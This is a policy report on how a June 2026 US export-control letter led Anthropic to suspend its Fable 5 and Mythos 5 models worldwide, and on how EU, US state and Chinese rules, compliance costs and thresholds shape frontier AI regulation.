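Akimitsu argues that China's hold on most minerals comes from the refineries it chose to build, not from geology. China has about a third of the world's graphite reserves and hardly any cobalt ore, yet it refines most of the world's supply of both. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and existing aluminium and zinc plants could in principle supply five times the gallium the world now produces. Companies in Australia, Canada, the United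 States and elsewhere have announced gallium recovery projects that need no new mine.

But a new producer risks bankruptcy if China lowers its prices, as happened to gallium producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan. Akimitsu therefore recommends that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price. Rare earths will take longer to replace, because new refineries take years to build and the usual magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong.

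## Eighteen days in June 2026: a ban on foreign access to two models

China's licences for gallium and American licences for chips apply to goods that cross borders. In June 2026 the US government applied the same kind of control to two AI models that stayed on their servers. It told Anthropic that foreigners could not use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide.

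### From voluntary review to global shutdown

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners with officials. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

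Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order also covered its foreign employees, and that it had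 to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business withdrew the two models for "all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request.

Lutnick gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and called the order a misunderstanding. Officials may also have been worried about who was using Mythos, since Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model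 Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions American concern that some organisations with access to it had close links to China.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

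He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and set aside compute for government testing.

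| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Paying customers worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 listed US institutions |
| 1 July | Paying customers worldwide | US institutions, with talks about partners abroad |

Accounts differ slightly on the dates. Anthropic's notices date the suspension to 12 June and Fable 5's return to 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the suspension a day after the letter, and some reports put Fable 5's return on 3 July.

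### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing a rule that covers a whole class of goods. But BIS, its export-control bureau, can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. This is called an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China.

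Two provisions supported the June letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under export law's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the order could apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's headquarters.

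Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority plausible, but how plausible depends on what it was controlling. Export law fits a model's weights best, since anyone who obtains them can run a copy. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had covered some weights. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees who handle them.

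A second possibility is that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which could cover working code for a cyberattack. On this theory, the government can restrict dangerous answers. To block harmless ones too, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two, which was the point in dispute.

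The broadest theory treats any use of the running model as an export. BIS's own opinions on cloud services suggested otherwise, and companies had relied on them. The House's January vote to give BIS power over remote access also suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported a risk from foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to use a provision about particular countries to require licences for every foreigner.

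Four members of Congress from both parties raised similar doubts on 18 June. They asked whether the department had held the consultation the law requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether freely available models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down. Since Lutnick withdrew the order soon afterwards, the courts may not settle the question until BIS sends another such letter.

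### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

A company that hosts a model can see a customer's payment details and internet address, but neither shows citizenship. Blocking foreign addresses would have stopped most users abroad, but not those using a VPN, nor a French engineer living in Boston, whom the order also covered. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

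Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could have built one by asking every user for a passport or proof of permanent residence and requiring business customers to do the same for their staff, but that would have taken far longer than an evening. The think tank CEPA argued that Anthropic could only have complied by firing its foreign employees. This seems too strong, because the order restricted access to two models, not employment.

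HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this data widely, it could obey a second order without cutting off Americans. That would make such an order easier for Washington to impose than the one in June, when American companies and voters also lost access to the model.

### How concentration gives one letter worldwide effect

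Enforcing chip controls requires tracking millions of chips through factories, distributors and customs offices, and many still get through. The June order required only a letter to Anthropic and worked the same evening, because Anthropic ran the only authorised copies of a model that few other developers could match. If twenty companies in ten countries had sold models as good as Fable 5, most foreign customers could have switched to one outside American jurisdiction the next morning.

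Vercel runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to many models. According to its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), four American AI developers received 95 per cent of what Vercel's customers spent on models in June, and Anthropic alone received 61 per cent. Letters to those four companies could therefore have disrupted nearly all of that spending. In the four days before Fable 5 became unavailable, it drew 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's established model.

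On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners. The administration had asked it to do so, and no letter was needed. For the next four days, the public had no access to the newest models from either of the two developers with the highest revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal.

Open-weight models are the exception, because no government can take back the copies once the weights are published. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The US government could still have forbidden Americans to use it.

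### Allies complain and ask for exemptions

Politicians across Europe's political spectrum drew the same conclusion. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) quoted Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, warning that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". The far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for national models. *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026) set out the demand of the European Parliament's liberal group for faster investment in computing and research. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

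Governments were more careful, because they wanted the models back. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation and said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The EU had a particular grievance because, according to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended the offer within days.

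The leaders of the G7 countries met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access to American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, but he also expected progress in the coming weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

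Diplomats discussed exempting "trusted partners". Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) says these could be countries or companies and that delegates raised the idea with Lutnick, while CEPA says Lutnick proposed it himself. He used the phrase in his second letter ten days later, which listed only American partners.

### Pax Silica

Eight days after the G7 summit, the European Commission announced that it had joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and critical minerals. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents joining as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026) reports that an official flew to the United States to sign. This was confirmed by Thomas Regnier, the spokesman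 who had said the Anthropic case underlined Europe's need for sovereignty. The Netherlands and Germany also joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* shows that national governments expected to approve the signature on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, so it was not Europe's answer to the ban. The ban didn't stop them either. Europe still needs chips designed in America and made in Asia, whether or not it builds its own models, and it can offer ASML's lithography machines in return.

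At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The US government was thus asking other governments to regulate AI lightly while it kept an American developer's models off the market.

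### Did customers move?

GLM-5.2 could hardly have come out at a better time for Z.ai. The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up* cites experts who thought the American restrictions had increased demand for it. The best figures on switching come from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, divides its June traffic by developer:

| Week | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
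|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 June | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The numbers only weakly support the post's conclusion that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. The GLM column appears to count only the new model, GLM-5.2. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2 per cent of the total, and lost much of that traffic when GLM-5.2 arrived. Z.ai's gain was therefore closer to five percentage points than seven. DeepSeek and Google lost 2.4 and 1.4 points between the second and fourth weeks, although no order affected them, so GLM-5.2 was evidently winning customers for reasons other than the ban.

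Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 per cent over the same two weeks, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens. Yet in the week before it released Fable 5 it had handled only

0.191 × 24 trillion ≈ 4.6 trillion,

so even during the ban it was about a fifth busier than at the start of the month.

Spending moved even less. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, close to its April level. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June, but the rise began before the ban, and these models received under 4 per cent of the spending. In July, 43.5 per cent of the American businesses covered by Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* were paying Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points from June.

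None of these sources separates foreign customers from American ones, and foreign customers had the stronger reason to leave. A cautious company might also have kept Anthropic as its main supplier and arranged a second one, which would hardly show in the traffic. The data do rule out a large, immediate shift away from Anthropic on these services.

### A short emergency or a precedent

The administration's defenders can point out that the ban ended quickly. The government had a security concern about one product, acted within days of its release, and lifted the controls once Anthropic had made changes. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that officials had worked diligently for "just two weeks" to protect both security and American leadership. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, and BIS did not publicly impose the same requirement on any other developer. On this view,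 the ban was much like a long service outage for foreign customers.

Others think the episode will shape what comes next. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use the best models are moving out of open politics and into national security, where a few officials set criteria that outsiders cannot see. It predicts that allies will invest more in national models and that poorer countries will rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the United States was "inaugurating an era" of using its AI as a weapon against allies. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thought some form of restriction would have come eventually and that only its suddenness was unexpected.

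The second letter is the best evidence for this view. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are already two versions of one model for different customers. For four days, more than 100 American institutions had the stronger version, while foreign organisations and ordinary Americans had neither. Access therefore depended on being on a list, and nationality mattered mainly in deciding who was on it. A government could easily keep such a list for every new model and add or remove allies as relations change.

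Sales since June seem to fit the first reading better, because foreign customers have not been permanently limited to a weaker model among those on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers the newest Fable to individuals and companies, both directly and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. But the government's position seems closer to the second reading, because when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

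As of December 2026, the June licence requirement no longer applies, and the executive order provides only for voluntary review before release. Developers choose who gets their most sensitive models, and those that take part in the review consult the government on that choice. BIS can still send an "is informed" letter to any American developer without notice, and foreign customers would probably learn of it when the model stopped responding.

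## One model under three sets of rules: the European Union, the United States and China

An order like the June letter is an emergency measure. A developer also has to meet standing rules in each market where it sells a model, and these rules vary widely. Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $50 billion wants to release one new model in the European Union, the United States and China in December 2026. It trained the model over three months with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the informal estimate for a 2026 frontier model.

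### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, explains. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical model used 130 times as much and, at an even pace, would have passed that threshold about 17 hours into training. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, and would probably do this before training began. The developer may argue that the model is safe despite its size.

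Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

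These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The hypothetical developer therefore risks a fine of up to $1.5 billion. The Commission may struggle to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

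Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. (The 180 signatories that Xinhua mentions belong to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.) Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but only an official technical standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

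The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. In May 2026 it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. One reason was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time.

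The model's chatbot must also tell people that they are talking to a machine and put machine-readable marks on the images, video and audio it generates. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as one of nine banned practices.

### The United States

No federal law requires the developer to test its model or get permission to release it. The White House's pre-release review is voluntary, so most of the binding rules written specifically for frontier models come from the states.

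California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

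New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Both laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The hypothetical developer must register with the state by 1 January. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

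Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In June 2026 two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed a three-year override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticised the proposal for doing too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft in September would override state laws in exchange for placing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of these proposals had become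 law by early December.

The two best-known state laws on frontier models, California's and New York's, are very similar, although the usual argument for an override is that companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that states work towards harmonised rules to reduce the burden on developers, and before New York's law took effect, the state aligned it with California's.

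### China

China requires approval before public release. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model or use one internally without following them. But if a public service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a provincial office tests the model before the national regulator decides. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. A company that builds an app on an approved model goes through a simpler registration.

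The model's answers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the government or divide the country. Technical guidance from February 2024, the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets out how to test for this. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. Developers should also not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its material is illegal or harmful.

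Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to give AI-generated content a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms have to check for the metadata label and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

The hypothetical developer would probably not reach the test. A commercial internet service needs a Chinese telecoms licence, which is hard for a foreign-owned company to get, and Chinese law restricts transfers of personal data abroad. An American product therefore usually needs a Chinese partner with its own approved model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

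| | European Union | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million of revenue | A public service that can influence opinion |
| Before release | Notify the Commission | Prepare a public report | Obtain approval |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from January | No separate deadline in the Interim Measures |
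| Control of political opinions | No general requirement | No general requirement | Strict limits |
| Main penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

### One version or several

Different rules don't always require different models. Safety tests, technical documentation and the protection of weights concern the model itself, so a developer can do most of this work once and use it in several markets. Following the strictest rule everywhere is often cheapest. A company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours would save little money by investigating it more slowly for California. A summary of training data published for the EU is also available to readers in the United States.

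Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect when the strict rule comes from the EU. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which put USB-C charging ports on its phones worldwide after the EU required them. They doubt that the AI Act will have the same effect, because companies can delay products in Europe and other governments are pushing in the opposite direction. Their doubt seems reasonable for the Act as a whole but less convincing for safety testing, because a developer has little reason to test the same model less thoroughly for American customers.

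Rules about users or answers are easier to meet locally than rules about training data. A company can add a label, change an age check or store customers' data in one region without altering the weights. In February 2025, OpenAI began offering some business customers data storage in Europe. Even a different policy on political answers may need only filters and some further training. But a rule that excludes sources of training data could require a new pretraining run, which would cost far more than paperwork, at the earlier estimate of $1.8 billion for a frontier run.

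Phone makers have avoided this by using different models in different countries. Samsung's Galaxy S24, released in January 2024, used Google's models in most of the world and Baidu's in China. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple had chosen Alibaba to supply AI for iPhones in China. Using a separate supplier in China increases fragmentation but also gives Chinese developers guaranteed business.

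China's content rules can also spread abroad through open weights. DeepSeek's R1 avoided some political questions even when other companies ran it on their own servers. Because R1's weights were open, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain it to answer those questions, and released its version in February 2025, less than a month after R1 came out.

### How long companies have withheld products

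The best-documented delays have lasted between one and nine months:

| Product | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | The privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data; service resumed in April 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Google's Bard in the EU | Google left the EU out of its wide release in May 2023 while the Irish privacy regulator sought information | 9 weeks |
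| Baidu's Ernie Bot in China | Baidu opened it to the general public in August 2023, after a limited release in March and regulatory approval | 5½ months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU | Apple cited the EU's competition rules for digital platforms; it launched in March 2025 | 5 months |
| Meta AI in the EU | Meta paused its plans in June 2024 after a request from the Irish privacy regulator; it launched a limited version in March 2025 | 9 months |

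Meta withheld some models from European developers. Its licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and for Llama 4 (April 2025) gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models.

Privacy and competition law caused most of these European delays. None resulted from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began only in August 2025. Companies lobbying for weaker rules also had reasons to exaggerate the legal obstacles. Regulation may not fully explain Ernie Bot's delay, because Baidu was still improving the product. The cases show that legal uncertainty can keep a product out of a market for months, but not how much the AI Act has added to such delays.

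A nine-month delay matters more at the frontier than in most industries. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, a nine-month delay leaves customers with models that can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest models can. A four-week delay reduces the length by about 11 per cent. The disadvantage disappears if the developer releases later models on time.

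### What compliance costs

A fixed compliance cost is lighter for a large company. Suppose the rules cost each developer $20 million a year. That is

$20 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.04%

of the hypothetical developer's revenue, but

$20 million ÷ $100 million = 20%

of a small company's. The large company would hardly notice the expense, while the small one might have to dismiss researchers.

Few measurements exist of what compliance costs frontier developers, because the duties are new and developers don't list these costs separately in their accounts. The available estimates concern other parts of the AI Act. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, forecast that a company making high-risk AI systems would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The higher set-up figure is negligible for a frontier developer,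 but it is about a third of a year's revenue for a recruitment software company with sales of €1 million. The Digital Omnibus postpones these rules and simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

Europe's privacy law provides better evidence of how rules affect competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined the outside technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, on more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising. Rules can therefore favour large firms, but the initial effect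 may fade.

For frontier developers, the break-even model from earlier gives a rough idea of scale. A market with gross profit of $60 billion and a fixed cost of $15 billion supports four developers. Adding $20 million to the fixed cost gives

60 ÷ 15.02 ≈ 3.995.

Compliance would have to cost billions of dollars a year to noticeably reduce the number of companies at the frontier. The cost matters more to followers. If Moonshot has about $450 million a year left after paying to serve its customers, as estimated earlier, a $20 million compliance bill would take more than 4 per cent of that.

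### How far thresholds protect small firms

Governments can avoid much of this burden by exempting small developers, but how well this works depends on which measure of size they use. At $2 per hour of H100 time, reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore cross the European threshold but would find the American one much harder to reach.

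Anthropic (2026) proposed a combined test in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The tests give different results for the same companies:

| Developer | EU systemic-risk rules | Full California and New York duties | Anthropic's June framework |
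|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical developer, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and $50 billion of revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Moonshot, with Kimi K3 | Probably covered | Uncertain | Probably covered |
| Start-up, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $100 million of revenue | Covered | Exempt | Exempt if it spends under $1 billion on research |

Kimi K3 is a difficult case. The earlier estimates of its pretraining compute range from about 10²⁵ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reinforcement learning could have pushed the total past 10²⁶. The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company growing as fast as Moonshot can be near the frontier before it qualifies as large. The EU exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

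Companies that adapt someone else's model have more protection, because the Commission's guidelines treat them as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. A firm that spends $100,000 customising Kimi K3 would use far less than that.

Thresholds answer most of the objection about small developers, but they leave two problems. First, a company that passes $500 million gets the additional duties all at once, and at that size a $20 million bill is still 4 per cent of revenue. Second, compute becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2029 could match one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments be ready to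 change the measure as well as the number. Anthropic's framework also suggests that thresholds might instead be based on capability. That would cover more of the small models that are dangerous, and so bring back some of the burden on small firms that the compute and revenue tests remove.

### Regulatory competition, arbitrage and capture

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade, and the government decides whether to enforce its rules against those that evade. A company that finds both complying and facing enforcement too expensive can leave the market. The result may be no regulation, local compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

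Comparing costs shows why penalties matter. A developer that thinks only about money complies if

cost of compliance < chance of a fine × size of the fine.

If compliance costs $20 million and the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, the hypothetical developer should comply if it expects even a 1.4 per cent chance of the full fine. For the company with revenue of $100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which at 2025 exchange rates is less than the cost of compliance. The fine alone might not persuade that company to comply, but losing access to the European market could. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is only $1 million, so the state must rely more on publicity, lawsuits by others and developers' need to keep their customers' trust.

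Governments also compete with one another, and a country can attract companies by offering weaker rules. Companies can play countries off against each other or move to the most lenient one, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. Moving the head office does little to escape the AI Act, because the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market. Companies can instead threaten to withhold products or to invest elsewhere. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that governments must choose between tolerating differences and evasion, which lets companies exploit the gaps, and insisting on their own rules everywhere, which fragments the market and costs developers economies of scale.

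Countries may therefore keep different but compatible rules, harmonise them by agreement, copy the strictest large market, or divide into separate AI markets. Lancieri and colleagues expect a mixture, with countries setting their own rules on the issues they care about most and cooperating on the rest. Frontier AI rules fit that prediction fairly well. American states have nearly harmonised theirs, and the EU's testing duties overlap with them, but China's political content rules have no equivalent in the EU or the United States.

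Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers rules to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Companies may persuade a government to do too little, as Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies did with Ireland's privacy regulator. Large companies may also support rules that they can afford to comply with but their smaller rivals can't.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

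On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace.

Under the proposed rules that Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A developer would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen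 (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put that wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are developing. In October he had already attacked a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

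He is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer the frontier. But his criticism is much weaker if the law also has a revenue or spending test, as Anthropic's June framework does. A start-up that customises a model for a bank would normally meet neither test and so have no obligations. Amodei's November principles are only an outline, so the burden on small firms depends on thresholds that Congress has yet to set.

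Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a serious argument against exempting small models. Congress can regulate a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone if danger depends mostly on size, but an exemption that protects competition also leaves the public exposed if a cheap model can help someone build a biological weapon.

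Amodei's main argument for a law is that voluntary promises don't bind everyone. A company that slows down to test its models loses customers to one that doesn't, and he warns that one company's defection could endanger the public. Anthropic has, on its own, delayed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research into more capable ones. The proposed law would require a wait at least four times as long. Anthropic may be unwilling to wait that long unless its rivals do. One would expect this whether its motive is safety, profit or both.

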